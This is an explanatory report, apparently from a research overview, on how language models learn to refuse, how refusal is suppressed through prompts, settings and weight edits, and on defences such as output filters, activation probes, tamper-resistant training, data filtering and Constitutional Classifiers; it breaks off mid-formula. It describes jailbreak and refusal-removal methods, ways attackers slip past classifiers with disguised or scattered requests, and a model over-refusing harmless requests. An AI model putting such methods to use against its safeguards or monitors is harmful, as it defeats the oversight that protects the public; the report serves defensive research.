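# Defences against refusal suppression in language models, and whether to publish attacks that bypass safety

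## What does it mean to suppress a model's refusal?

A large language model is a neural network that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google offer these models to the public as assistants and train them to decline some requests, such as help making a biological weapon. Refusal is this trained behaviour of declining requests that the model classifies as harmful. Refusal suppression is any method that stops a model from refusing. Some methods use the wording of the prompt, some use the settings of the interface, and some change the model's weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. A jailbreak is any technique that gets a model to produce what its safeguards should have blocked, whichever safeguard it defeats.

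Refusal suppression is possible because developers teach a model to refuse after it has acquired its knowledge, and this later training mostly leaves that knowledge in place.

### How a model learns to refuse

In pretraining, the model learns to predict the text of hundreds of millions of documents. Some of these cover virology or software flaws, and a model that predicts them well has learned a good deal about those subjects. At this stage it has at most a faint tendency to refuse requests.

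The developer then trains the model further. *Targeting Alignment* (Noirot Ferrand, Beugin and colleagues, 2025) lists the usual methods. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer shows the model sample answers from people. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the developer trains a second network to score answers and uses the scores as a reward. Direct preference optimisation serves a similar purpose without the second network. If the sample answers include refusals, or the scores favour a refusal over a recipe for poison, the model learns to refuse.

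This further training, or fine-tuning, "rarely alters the underlying model capabilities" and typically adds a thin "wrapper" on top of them, according to a 2023 finding by Jain and colleagues quoted in *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025). The research institute Ai2 publishes snapshots from the training of its open model, OLMo-3, which allow a closer look. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) followed that model's internal representation of moral content through 25 stages of training. The representation took shape during pretraining, and fine-tuning later rotated it once, by about 40 degrees, without rebuilding it. The refusal mechanism had little precedent in the pretrained model. Its similarity to its counterpart there was 0.155, on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. Removing the mechanism cut refusals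 from 25% of the test requests to none, while the model's score on moral judgement barely moved (0.73 against 0.75).

A starting rate of 25% is low, and a grasp of morality differs from knowledge of pathogens. The evidence on dangerous knowledge is more practical. *Fool's Gold* (Russinovich, 2026) reviews several ways of removing refusal from a model's weights and concludes that they leave much of the underlying capability accessible.

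### A classifier inside the model

Noirot Ferrand and colleagues suggest thinking of refusal as a classifier, embedded in the model by training, that sorts requests into those to answer and those to decline. To test this, they took only the early layers of five models, trained a small component on top, and checked how well it predicted whether the whole model would refuse. The best of these cut-down versions scored above 80% on F1, a measure that accounts for both misses and false alarms, with as little as 20% of the model. This fits the hypothesis but doesn't prove it, because whatever separates the two kinds of request in the early layers need not be one self-contained part.

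Picturing refusal as a classifier is still useful because it makes the errors easy to describe. The classifier can let a harmful request through, which is a jailbreak, or stop a harmless one, which researchers call over-refusal. A jailbreak leaves the rest of the model as capable as before, so an attacker only has to change one decision and does not have to teach the model anything.

In August 2025, OpenAI moved away from refusal-based training with GPT-5 and adopted a method called safe-completion, which it says improves both helpfulness and safety. According to SC Media's *GPT-5 jailbreaks reported despite OpenAI’s new safety-training method*, several groups of researchers reportedly still jailbroke the model.

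### Early explanations, and what later work changed

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023), an early systematic account of why refusal fails, uses "refusal suppression" much more narrowly than this report does, for one family of prompts only. It proposes two causes of refusal failure.

One way to suppress a model's refusal is to exploit competing objectives. Developers train the same model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and be safe, and a prompt can make refusing conflict with the model's other training. Another way is to exploit mismatched generalisation. Pretraining covers far more kinds of text than safety training does, so a model can handle some kinds of request that it never learned to refuse.

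Wei and colleagues tried 30 methods, most of them based on these two ideas, on GPT-4, Claude v1.3 and the smaller GPT-3.5 Turbo. Their main test set was 32 harmful requests from the developers' own red-teaming (attacking a system with permission to find its weaknesses). Most methods worked on fewer than half of the requests, but for each of the 32, at least one method got GPT-4 to answer, and the same was true of Claude. On 317 further requests that were not used to design the attacks, at least one of the top three methods worked on 96% with GPT-4 and 99% with Claude.

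In that study, Claude v1.3 withstood every role-play attack, apparently because Anthropic had trained it against them, but other attacks still worked. GPT-4 answered some disguised requests that GPT-3.5 Turbo could not decipher, so its greater capability gave it an additional weakness. Wei and colleagues concluded that scale alone would fix neither cause. They thought a full solution to competing objectives might require building in human values from pretraining onwards. Researchers have since taken up that suggestion, mostly by filtering the training data, though *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) argues that a model can generalise to unsafe behaviour even from entirely safe data.

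The models in that study are long out of date, and its success rates no longer describe current models. The next big step was to study what happens inside a model. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) examined 13 open chat models with between 1.8 and 72 billion parameters. As a model processes text, its layers pass along long lists of numbers, called activations. Each list marks a point in a space of many dimensions, and a direction in that space can correspond to a concept or a behaviour. Arditi and colleagues found one direction in every model that controlled refusal. Erasing it made the models comply with harmful requests, with little effect on their other abilities, and adding it made them refuse harmless requests. For example, one model declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

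That result explained why refusal could be removed so cleanly, but it was too simple as a description of refusal. *Minionese* (2026) summarises 2025 work by Wollschläger and colleagues, who found families of directions that can each control refusal. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026), Joad, Hawasly and colleagues computed separate directions for 11 sets of prompts, ranging from hate speech to questions too incomplete to answer. The directions differed considerably, with typical similarities of 0.4 to 0.6, but strengthening any one of them had nearly the same effect of increasing refusals of both harmful and harmless requests. The choice of direction mostly changed the style of the refusal. Removing the safety-related direction still left a refusal rate of roughly 0.3 to 0.5 on requests that were incomplete or beyond the model's abilities, so those refusals must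 depend partly on something else.

Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2026) support part of the original claim in *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces*. In their analysis, a single direction captures refusals of harmful requests, whereas over-refusals vary with the task. A developer who weakens the general refusal direction to reduce over-refusal will therefore damage the useful refusals and fix the unwanted ones only by accident.

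Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) made a more consequential revision in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*. They found that a model's activations have one direction for whether a request is harmful and another for whether to refuse it. To tell the two apart, they followed harmless requests with a question about whether the request could cause harm. Pushing the activations along the harmfulness direction changed the model's answer from no to yes, while pushing them along the refusal direction generally left it at no. The same refusal push makes a model refuse ordinary requests. Some jailbreaks lowered the refusal signal but left the harmfulness signal high. Retraining a model to accept harmful requests also had little effect on its internal representation of which requests were harmful. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026) uses this separation as the starting point for a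 defence.

So the single classifier is better understood as two steps, recognising harm and then acting on it, and an attack can break the second step while the first still works. This also complicates Wei and colleagues' account of mismatched generalisation, in which safety training fails to reach unfamiliar kinds of input. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) examined a model that works in English and several Indian languages and refuses unevenly across them. Its middle layers detected harm in every language, though the signal was stronger in English. The refusal took shape in later layers, along directions almost unrelated to the detection. In that model, at least, the safety training had reached the other languages but fell short in the step from detection to refusal.

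It is uncertain how far these findings apply to the largest models. Most of these experiments used open models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, while the recent open model Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion, according to Russinovich. Refusal also differs between model families. Reblitz-Richardson found that it depends on a narrow harm signal in OLMo-3 but on moral content more broadly in Llama.

### Prompts, settings and weights

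Methods of refusal suppression differ most in the access they need. Anyone who can type to a model can try to word a request so that the model doesn't refuse it, and all but one of the methods Wei and colleagues tested needed only this access.

Other methods require control over how the model is set up. Developers who build products on a model can often write its system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before the user's first message. Wei and colleagues tried one hostile system prompt, and GPT-4 answered 53% of the 32 requests, while GPT-3.5 Turbo answered 88%. Russinovich notes that another setting, whether a model's step-by-step reasoning is on or off, measurably changes the results of attacks.

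The remaining methods change the weights, either by editing them directly or by training the model further. They require possession of the weights or some other way to alter them, so it matters whether a model is hosted or open-weight. A hosted model runs on the servers of its developer or another provider, and users can only send it requests. An open-weight model has weights that anyone can download, run and alter.

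The developer of a hosted model can monitor how people use it, check its inputs and outputs, and withdraw it. The US government barred foreign nationals from using two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, after learning of a reported jailbreak of Fable 5. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company could not reliably check nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone in June 2026. It then trained a new safeguard against the reported technique and restored access to Fable 5 on 1 July.

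None of this is possible with open weights. No one can recall downloaded copies, and anyone who has one can run it without the checks that surround the model. O'Brien and colleagues report that further training could consistently undo existing safeguards trained into the weights within several hundred steps or fewer. According to Russinovich, versions without refusal appear within days of the release of essentially every popular open model. He adds that the open models Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 approach the strongest proprietary systems, so people who download these versions are no longer getting a weak model.

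### Narrow and universal jailbreaks

Jailbreaks also differ in how broadly they work. A narrow jailbreak gets one or a few specific behaviours out of a model. A universal jailbreak is a single technique that works on most harmful requests in a domain such as biology or hacking. Breadth matters because serious harm usually takes many steps, and someone with a narrow jailbreak may get help with one step but not the rest.

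OpenAI's *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty* (2025) tested for universal jailbreaks by inviting researchers to find one prompt that would get all ten of its biology and chemistry safety questions answered, starting from a fresh chat. In July 2026, OpenAI made the programme permanent for its newer models and doubled the reward for a universal jailbreak to $50,000 (OpenAI, 2026). Requiring all ten answers makes it easy to decide who wins the prize, but the threshold is somewhat arbitrary, since a prompt that gets eight answers is still fairly broad. In a draft framework for rating jailbreaks, Anthropic treats universality as a matter of degree, based on how many distinct tasks the same technique works on.

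This distinction was central to the Fable 5 episode. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* described the reported technique as a narrow one that had led the model to find a few minor software flaws, which other public models could also find. Anthropic wrote that no tester had found a universal jailbreak of Fable 5 after thousands of hours of red-teaming. The company was judging its own product, and the government evidently took the report more seriously. Anthropic also conceded that every safeguard in the industry is open to narrow jailbreaks and that someone will probably find universal ones eventually.

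Developers therefore have to plan for refusal to fail, and research on harmfulness signals gives some reason to think a second check could work. Zhao and colleagues built a detector from the model's own harmfulness signal. It caught 75% of the requests that had persuaded the model Qwen2 to comply, while Llama Guard 3, a separate safety model, caught 17.8%. *HARC* (2026) starts from the hypothesis that a model may still register harm while writing an answer it should have refused to give. Anthropic already runs separate classifiers and monitoring alongside refusal training. However, Wei and colleagues warned in 2023 that a checker less capable than the model may not be able to interpret what the model can write.

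## What kinds of defence are there against refusal suppression?

Some defences make refusal harder to overcome with prompts or to remove from the weights. Others limit the harm when refusal fails, either by blocking harmful answers before they reach the user or by ensuring that the model can provide little useful help. The choice depends heavily on who runs the model. The developer of a hosted model can add checks around it, but anyone who downloads an open-weight model can run it without them, so a lasting defence has to be part of the weights.

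### Checks around a hosted model

Developers protect refusal in hosted models mostly by training them, for instance on examples of known jailbreaks, and by putting standing instructions in the system prompt. The other defences are meant for requests that get past both.

An input filter checks the user's request and can block it before the model answers. Because it checks only the request, it misses requests that look harmless but lead to a dangerous answer, and it can block an alarming question that the model would have answered with safety advice.

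An output filter reads what the model writes and can stop it from reaching the user. It works regardless of how the user got the model to comply, so it can catch harmful output from a new jailbreak. But an answer can be hard to classify on its own, since a list of temperatures and times may mean little without the question. Some filters, called exchange classifiers, classify the answer together with the conversation that produced it. Output filters also miss harmful content in a form they can't interpret, and Wei and colleagues worried that checkers weaker than the model would have this problem.

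A probe is a small classifier that reads the model's activations instead of its text. The detector that Zhao and colleagues built from a model's harmfulness signal is one example. A probe adds little computation because the model has already computed its activations. It can also detect signs of harm that the wording disguises, but only if the model represents that harm in its activations.

If these checks judge one conversation at a time, they can miss a person who splits a dangerous project into questions that are each harmless. Monitoring an account over weeks gives the developer a better chance of noticing the pattern and then warning the customer or closing the account. This doesn't help much against someone who uses many accounts or gets what they need on the first day.

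Developers can also analyse requests across many accounts. If the same odd prompt suddenly appears in hundreds of them, a jailbreak is probably spreading, even if each use looks unremarkable. But rare misuse is easy to miss among so many requests, and the analysis often comes too late to stop the first answers. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) lists misuse monitoring and "know your customer" checks on users among the advantages of hosted models.

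Identity checks also let a developer block some dangerous subjects for the public but open them to vetted users, such as security researchers who need to study attacks. The developer then doesn't have to guess a person's intentions from one request. This approach fails if a vetted user is malicious or loses control of the account, and it requires a reliable way to check who users are, which Anthropic lacked in the Fable 5 episode.

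### The simplest output filter

The simplest output filter looks for exact strings. Companies that build products on a language model sometimes put passwords or access codes in the system prompt, and users can trick the model into revealing them. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026) tested nine set-ups against such attacks, including one with no defence. They gave Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro three secrets to keep and switched off its built-in safety filters. A second system, also running on Gemini, then tried to extract the secrets. It made ten attempts per round for up to 500 rounds, using the responses from each round to improve the next ten attempts.

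Telling the model never to reveal the secrets worked until round 49, when the attacker got a near-complete leak. The longest-lasting arrangement of such instructions held until round 277. The input filter, which combined fixed patterns with a language model as judge, failed sooner than any of them, at round 39. The output filter blocked any response that contained text from the system prompt, and nothing leaked in 15,000 attacks. The figure of 15,000 is doubtful, because the paper describes six runs of 5,000 attacks each, or 30,000 in total. In three of the six runs, the filter worked alongside all the other defences.

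The perfect score is also less impressive than it looks, because Deep and colleagues counted leaks by searching for matching text, which is nearly the same test that the filter applied. They acknowledge that a response that reworded or encoded a secret would pass the filter and go uncounted. Most of them work for Swept AI, a company that sells this kind of testing. The comparison between defences is more informative, since the same scoring showed severe leaks in every defence that relied on the model or on an input filter alone.

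An exact-match filter suits this task because the developer knows every forbidden string in advance. No argument from the user can change whether a string appears in a response. A long random password also almost never appears by accident, so a filter that looks only for passwords would block almost nothing by mistake.

A list cannot cover all dangerous knowledge, because countless sentences, in any language, can convey the same step in making a toxin. The same sentence may also be harmless in a history lesson and dangerous in a set of instructions. A filter for forbidden meanings therefore has to classify text by its meaning and context, usually with a trained classifier, and it will block some harmless text and miss some dangerous text.

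### How much a second layer helps

Every check misses some harmful requests, so developers often combine several. If two layers each miss 10% of harmful requests, the share that gets past both is 10% multiplied by the fraction of the first layer's misses that the second layer also misses.

Suppose two layers of defence each miss 10% of harmful requests. Out of 1,000 such requests, the first layer lets 100 through. If the layers' errors are independent, the second layer misses 10 of those 100, and the combined miss rate is 1%. If it misses half of the 100, the combined rate is 5%. If it misses all of them, the combined rate stays at 10%.

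Assuming that layers of defence fail independently is optimistic, because two classifiers trained on the same examples probably miss some of the same harmful requests. An attacker also looks for requests that get past both. A developer gains more from layers that use different evidence, such as a filter on the text and a probe on the model's activations. However, layers that make different mistakes can block more harmless requests in total. If each layer blocks 1% of harmless requests, the pair blocks 1% when both block the same requests and up to 2% when they block different ones.

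Deep and colleagues also tested layering by combining all their defences except the output filter, and 23 of 5,000 attacks caused a leak. The worst leak scored 0.1 on their 0-to-1 severity scale, compared with at least 0.9 for each of those defences used alone. Layering imperfect defences therefore limited the damage a good deal, at least for this attacker and within 500 rounds.

### Making refusal harder to remove from open weights

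Casper and colleagues argue that enough further training can undo any safeguard, even one inside the weights, so a developer can only hope to make removal take more training. Researchers call this tamper resistance, and often measure it by the number of training steps or tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes) needed to remove the safeguard. Nobody can patch the copies that people have already downloaded, which is also relevant to whether to publish an attack.

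A model usually refuses in the first few words of its answer, so an attacker has only a small part of the answer to target. Russinovich describes extended-refusal fine-tuning, which protects the refusal by spreading it over many tokens. Another method adds a false signal to the model's activations as a decoy, so that an attacker who tries to delete the refusal direction deletes the decoy instead. Attackers who took the decoy into account still succeeded 65% of the time.

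Other developers simulate the removal of refusal during training, check how the altered model behaves, and adjust the original weights so that the model would keep refusing after such an attack. TAR does this for harmful fine-tuning. A related method, SEAM, links harmful and useful abilities, so that training the model on harmful material also makes it worse at useful tasks.

Both methods assume that an attacker needs to train the model. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, showed that known techniques that involve no training can defeat them, because the model still has the knowledge. On one set of harmful requests, these techniques raised the share answered by a Llama model with 8 billion parameters from 2% to 73% when it was defended with SEAM, and from 5% to 26% when it was defended with TAR. These figures somewhat overstate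 the attack's success, since a request counted as answered if any of up to 96 variants worked. However, ten well-chosen variants achieved about 85% of the full effect on average.

Kuo and colleagues then added this kind of removal to the rehearsal and called the method ART. It reduced the attacks' success rates by 10–20%. According to Russinovich, variants of the attack still succeeded 49–68% of the time in ART's own evaluation, so rehearsal helps but is far from sufficient.

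Circuit breakers are meant to disrupt harmful answers without relying on the model to decide to refuse. As O'Brien and colleagues describe them, the developer trains small additions to several of the model's layers to keep activations on harmless text as they were and to turn activations on harmful text in an unrelated direction. If this works, it scrambles the processing that a harmful answer depends on.

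Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) compared such defences under the same conditions in *TamperBench*, subjecting 21 open-weight models to nine kinds of tampering. They ran 40 trials for each combination of model and attack to find the most effective settings. They excluded attacks that lowered the model's score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning by more than 10%, because a badly damaged model may be of little use to an attacker.

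Each of the 21 models scored above 0.74 under at least one attack, on a scale from 0 to 1 for how fully and convincingly a model answers harmful requests. The highest score under any attack was 0.88 for an undefended Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters and 0.87 for a version defended with an extension of circuit breaking. TAR lowered the highest score by 0.12, but the defended model scored only about 18% on the general test, compared with about 45% for the undefended one. Part of that drop came from the defended model failing to follow the required answer format. Attacks had similar results in smaller trials on models with 32 and 70 billion parameters, so greater size didn't protect the models.

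Some defences did better against a deliberately weak attack, with at most 64 training steps and only 2% harmful examples. After Hossain and colleagues tuned the Booster defence for this case, it reduced the harm score from 0.56 to 0.07 on one model, but only to 0.41 on another. Such defences might be worthwhile where customers weaken a model's refusal by accident, but the published claims look too optimistic about determined attackers. A review by Casper and colleagues, cited by Hossain and colleagues, observed that developers of these defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of training steps, while outside testers find that the best withstand only several hundred.

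### Leaving dangerous material out of training

A developer can try to keep a model from acquiring dangerous knowledge, instead of guarding that knowledge afterwards. O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, with and without text related to biological threats. They flagged documents in the training data that contained at least two terms from a blocklist. In the strictest version, they removed all the flagged documents, about 8% of the pretraining data. In a milder version, they ran a classifier on some of the flagged documents and kept those classified as safe. The filtering took less than 1% of the computation needed for training.

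The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of biothreat-related text, more than ten times as much as defences added after pretraining could withstand. O'Brien and colleagues saw no loss of unrelated abilities. The models could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt or through a search tool. Circuit breakers helped with that problem, but no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the information.

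Filtering also works for models that learn from protein sequences instead of ordinary language. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), removing viral proteins from the training data reduced performance on virus-related tasks, and more so in larger models. Restoring the lost ability also took more resources in larger models, which is encouraging for their developers.

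In *DETER* (November 2026), Glarou and Jaggi went further and trained models against the unwanted subject, using medicine as a harmless stand-in. They removed the documents that were most medical and pretrained on the rest, but every 50 steps they took one step in the opposite direction on some of the removed documents, so that the model became worse at predicting them. They then counted how many tokens of medical text an attacker needed to make the model predict such text as well as an unfiltered model does.

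In their smallest model, with 113 million parameters, undoing this treatment took about three times as much text as undoing filtering alone. In the largest, with about a billion parameters, it took 20 times as much. General performance hardly suffered, but the model became worse at biology, the closest subject they wanted to keep. The barrier was still low in absolute terms, since the attacker needed 2.1 million tokens, or roughly 0.01% of the text used in pretraining. Undoing filtering alone took 0.1 million tokens, far fewer than O'Brien and colleagues' 300 million, but the two studies used different subjects, models and criteria for success.

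In *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (October 2026), Rosati, Carbo and colleagues question whether such counts measure lasting protection at all. Two sets of weights can produce identical answers yet learn at different speeds, and an attacker can choose the faster version before training begins. A guarantee therefore cannot rest only on how much information about a subject the model contains. The researchers construct a simple mathematical example that contains no information about the task but learns it in one training step.

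They then tested this on the models from O'Brien and colleagues. The strictly filtered model originally reached 58.5% accuracy on the attacker's training questions. After an adjustment to its weights that took little compute and didn't change its answers, it reached 69.3%, almost the same as the unfiltered model's 68.9%. A similar adjustment made the unfiltered model learn more slowly than the filtered one, so a developer could make a model look resistant without any filtering.

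This result weakens the case for filtering but doesn't overturn it. Rosati and colleagues ran each attack only three times, for only 293 updates. On questions that the attacker hadn't trained on, the adjusted filtered model still scored 54%, against 60% for the unfiltered one. They also don't dispute that a filtered model starts out knowing less, which matters against people who never alter the weights. But anyone who measures tamper resistance should now include such adjustments among the attacks, and the same presumably applies to tests like Glarou and Jaggi's.

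The Chinese company Moonshot has used data removal in Kimi K3.1 Pro, a leading open-weight model. According to *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model As Fears Grow* (2026), it removed cyber-related data from the training text and reinforcement learning environments but kept general coding skills. The company said it didn't want to release open weights that would extend "the absolute frontier of cyber capability".

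*Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Moonshot measured the effect with its own test of exploiting real software flaws. A version trained without the cuts solved 90.5% of the tasks and the released model solved 81%, so the share of failed tasks doubled from 9.5% to 19%. A rival open model from DeepSeek scored between the two, at 85.7%.

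Even so, the released model is far better at hacking than its predecessor, Kimi K3, which solved 33.3%. The UK AI Security Institute's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the model matched Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on three new cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks. No open-weight model had reached that level before. Moonshot's scores also don't show how much more training it would take to restore the missing skill.

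Hacking is probably a hard case for filtering training data, because it draws on many of the same skills as ordinary programming and defensive security. Casper and colleagues conclude that filtering out whole areas of science or engineering can build durable safeguards. They leave open how useful filtering is for abilities closely intertwined with beneficial ones, such as hacking. They also cite a test in which filtering was ineffective for gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model, so the details of the method evidently matter.

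### Fool's Gold: changing what the model says after refusal is gone

Data removal has to happen before or during pretraining, so it can't help a developer who has already trained a model. In August 2026, Russinovich proposed another option, Fool's Gold, which trains the model to give fluent but wrong answers to dangerous requests after an attacker has removed refusal. As long as refusal is intact, the model should behave as before. Some of the attacker's answers will still be right, but they will often be wrong, with no sign of which ones are. Because acting on instructions for a chemical weapon is slow and expensive, this makes the model much less useful to the attacker.

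Russinovich first removes refusal from a copy of the model and collects its answers to dangerous requests. That copy then rewrites each answer so that one critical element, such as a quantity or a temperature, is false. He trains the original model on these decoys while simulating the removal of refusal and penalising changes to its normal behaviour. Finally, he attacks the new model, samples its answers, and trains it to prefer fatally flawed answers to usable ones.

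A harmless experiment shows why the simulation matters. Russinovich trained a model to produce a marker phrase in response to certain prompts. With the simulation, the phrase appeared in 0.55% of responses while refusal was intact and in 99.98% after refusal was removed. With ordinary training, it appeared in 78.31% of responses before the removal and 0.14% after.

Seven of the eight models he treated met the criteria he had set in advance. After a fresh attack, 51–90% of each of these models' answers to dangerous requests contained a flaw that would make the procedure fail, which was 27–84 percentage points more than in undefended models after an attack. A language model, GPT-4.1, judged whether the answers had such a flaw. The method didn't work on the eighth model, where only 20% of answers had one.

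Attackers who asked repeatedly did better. By combining 64 answers to the same request, Russinovich could assemble a fully correct procedure for 8.3% of the 24 test requests with Qwen3-14B and 62.5% with Qwen3.5-27B. He calls the second result an important failure of the defence. Flawed answers mainly protect against this attack when the same errors appear more often than the correct details, or when the correct details rarely appear.

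He also tried to remove the defence through training. Reinforcement learning that rewarded Qwen3-14B for complying left more than half of its answers fatally flawed, because the reward did not depend on whether an answer was correct. Training on answers from another model that did not refuse worked better, reducing the share of fatally flawed answers from 83% to 30%. Even then, only 6.8% of the defended model's answers were fully usable, compared with 15.4% for an undefended model after refusal removal. An attacker with a good outside source of information can therefore undo much of the defence, but also has less need of the model.

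The method doesn't respond to jailbreaks that work through the prompt. Under those attacks, the defended Qwen3-14B gave flawed answers about as often as the original (18.6% against 20.0%). The method also works only if no undefended copy of the model is public, so it can protect new releases but not old ones. Most current benchmarks would not detect its effect because they check only whether a model complies, and by that measure the attack would appear almost completely successful.

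Deliberately wrong answers can also do harm. Someone who innocently uses a modified copy of the model may receive confident falsehoods, and an error in a chemical procedure can make it more dangerous instead of useless. In Russinovich's audit, 6.9% of the defended models' outputs potentially increased the hazard, compared with 1.3% of the naturally flawed outputs from undefended models. He considers building reliably safe decoy answers an unsolved problem and an obstacle to deployment.

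## How does an output filter decide what to block?

A modern output filter scores how likely text is to be harmful and stops the answer when the score passes a threshold. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are a well-documented example. They check conversations with its Claude models for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic described a first version in January 2025 and, in January 2026, a successor that needs much less compute.

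### Turning written rules into training data

A classifier learns from many labelled examples of harmful and harmless text, but real conversations about making chemical weapons are rare. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, therefore used a language model to generate examples from a constitution, a list of rules in plain English that names forbidden and allowed subjects. Their example rules for chemical weapons forbid help with acquiring restricted chemicals or scaling up their production, but allow explaining high-school chemistry and listing common medications.

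The allowed list also includes some harmful subjects unrelated to chemistry, such as making counterfeit money, because the classifier only has to detect one kind of danger. Other safeguards have to deal with counterfeiting.

Anthropic had trained one version of the model only to be helpful, so it rarely refused. This version wrote questions about each subject, along with harmful and harmless answers, and another model removed any remaining refusals. Sharma and colleagues then translated and paraphrased the examples, varied the system prompts and applied known jailbreak techniques to make the data more diverse. They also added harmless text from outside contractors. When a new danger appears, Anthropic can add it to the constitution and generate new examples without collecting any by hand.

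Adding examples generated from the list of allowed subjects improved robustness by more than 40%, even though the training data already contained a fixed pool of harmless text. This is probably because Sharma and colleagues limited how many harmless requests each classifier could block. A classifier that confuses ordinary chemistry with weapons chemistry can meet that limit only if its threshold for blocking is high, and then it misses more attacks.

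Classifiers also performed better when they were trained from a freshly pretrained model than from one already trained to be harmless. The harmless model may have learned to treat any discussion of explosives as dangerous, while the constitution prohibits only some of it.

### Scoring an answer before it is finished

The first version used two fine-tuned language models as classifiers. The input classifier processed the prompt and output its classification as the next word. Anthropic also trained it to block prompts that set up a code or another way to disguise the answer, because the output classifier might not be able to interpret a disguised answer.

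The output classifier had to work while the model was still writing, because chat assistants stream their answers to users. A filter that waits for the complete answer either acts too late or makes everyone wait. Sharma and colleagues therefore added a small component to the classifier that estimated, after every token, the probability that the complete answer would be harmful given the text so far. The stream stopped as soon as this score passed the threshold. Classifiers that output their verdict as a word were more accurate, but Anthropic accepted the lower accuracy because the scoring component made streaming simpler to implement.

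Each training example had only one label, harmful or harmless, but the output classifier made a prediction at every token. Training compared each prediction with that label and added up the errors. Over time, the training method gradually replaced the current score with the highest score so far. This matches how the filter works in use, where one high score stops the answer permanently.

To find out whether the filter stopped answers early enough, Sharma and colleagues ran the system on 10,000 answers to jailbreak attempts about chemical weapons, and it blocked 96.7%. They then took the answers that only the output classifier had caught and cut each one at the point where the stream would have stopped. A language model judged that 117 of these fragments, or about 1.2% of the attempts, were already harmful. Stopping an answer in time also depends on the surrounding software. During red-teaming,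 an implementation error let participants receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer.

### Why reading the output alone was not enough

In the first version of Constitutional Classifiers, one classifier checked the prompt and another checked the model's output without access to the prompt. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that some attackers got past this version by scattering a harmful request through harmless material, and others by having the model answer in disguised language that made sense only alongside the prompt. Neither the prompt nor the output looked dangerous enough by itself to be blocked.

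Such disguises can also make the model less useful to the attacker. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, Claude Opus 4 answered 74.2% correctly in normal use but only 32.3% under one of these attacks and 49% under another. The gap between the two attacks suggests that attackers could find disguises that reduce accuracy less.

Anthropic's solution was an exchange classifier, which assesses the prompt first and then checks the growing answer in batches of tokens, each time in its full context. The system stores its earlier processing of the prompt, so it doesn't have to start again with every batch. Anthropic's existing input classifier worked well as an exchange classifier, so the company didn't need a new training method.

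The change roughly halved the rate at which red-teamers found serious vulnerabilities. It also made the safeguards 50% more expensive to run, because Anthropic replaced the smaller model behind the old output classifier with one the size of Claude Haiku 3.5, which checked every answer. Most of the later design aimed to reduce this cost.

### The probe

Much of the saving came from adding a probe. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues had found in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (2025) that simple probes could perform as well as a separate classifier 2% of the size of the guarded model, with almost no extra computation.

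The probe in the 2026 system is linear, which means that it multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results. For the token at position $t$, it computes

$$z_t = w \cdot a_t + b$$

where $a_t$ is the list of activations from all the layers at that token, $w$ is an equally long list of weights, and $b$ is a constant. The result, $z_t$, is called a logit and can be any number. A standard function, $1/(1+e^{-z})$, converts it into a probability of harm. A logit of 0 corresponds to 50%, a logit of 3 to about 95%, and a logit of −4 to about 2%.

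A single token can get a high logit by accident, perhaps because it names a toxin in a history lesson. Cunningham and colleagues therefore average the logits of the latest 16 tokens during training:

$$\bar z_t = \frac{1}{16}\left(z_t + z_{t-1} + \dots + z_{t-15}\right)$$

Averaging gives steady evidence of harm more weight than a single spike. Suppose a filter averages the logits of four tokens and flags any average above 0. Logits of −4, −4, 6 and −4 average −1.5, so the text passes, although the 6 alone corresponds to a 99.8% probability of harm. Logits of 2, 3, 3 and 4 average 3, so the filter flags the text, even though none of them is as high as 6.

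Cunningham and colleagues found that a window of about 16 tokens worked best among the sizes they tried. Much longer windows did worse, presumably because they dilute short harmful passages. In live use, Anthropic replaces the window with a running average that gives recent tokens more weight, so the system stores only one number between tokens instead of the last 16 logits.

When the filter used activations from every layer, about 1.4% of the attacks in a test set of roughly 7,000 red-teaming exchanges succeeded. Every version that used fewer layers did worse.

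### Why a harmless opening should get a low score

Anthropic labels whole exchanges, so the training data doesn't show where the harm begins. Two answers might open with the same harmless paragraph on laboratory safety, after which one explains how to make a weapon and the other stays harmless. If training gives every token equal weight, it penalises the probe for scoring that paragraph low in the harmful answer and for scoring it high in the harmless one. The probe does best by giving the paragraph a 50% probability of harm, even though it contains nothing dangerous. A filter using these scores would interrupt many ordinary answers, or would need a threshold so high that it missed real harm.

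Cunningham and colleagues solve this by giving more weight to positions where the smoothed logit is high. They compute the usual prediction error at each position and multiply it by

$$q_t = \frac{e^{\bar z_t/\tau}}{\sum_s e^{\bar z_s/\tau}}$$

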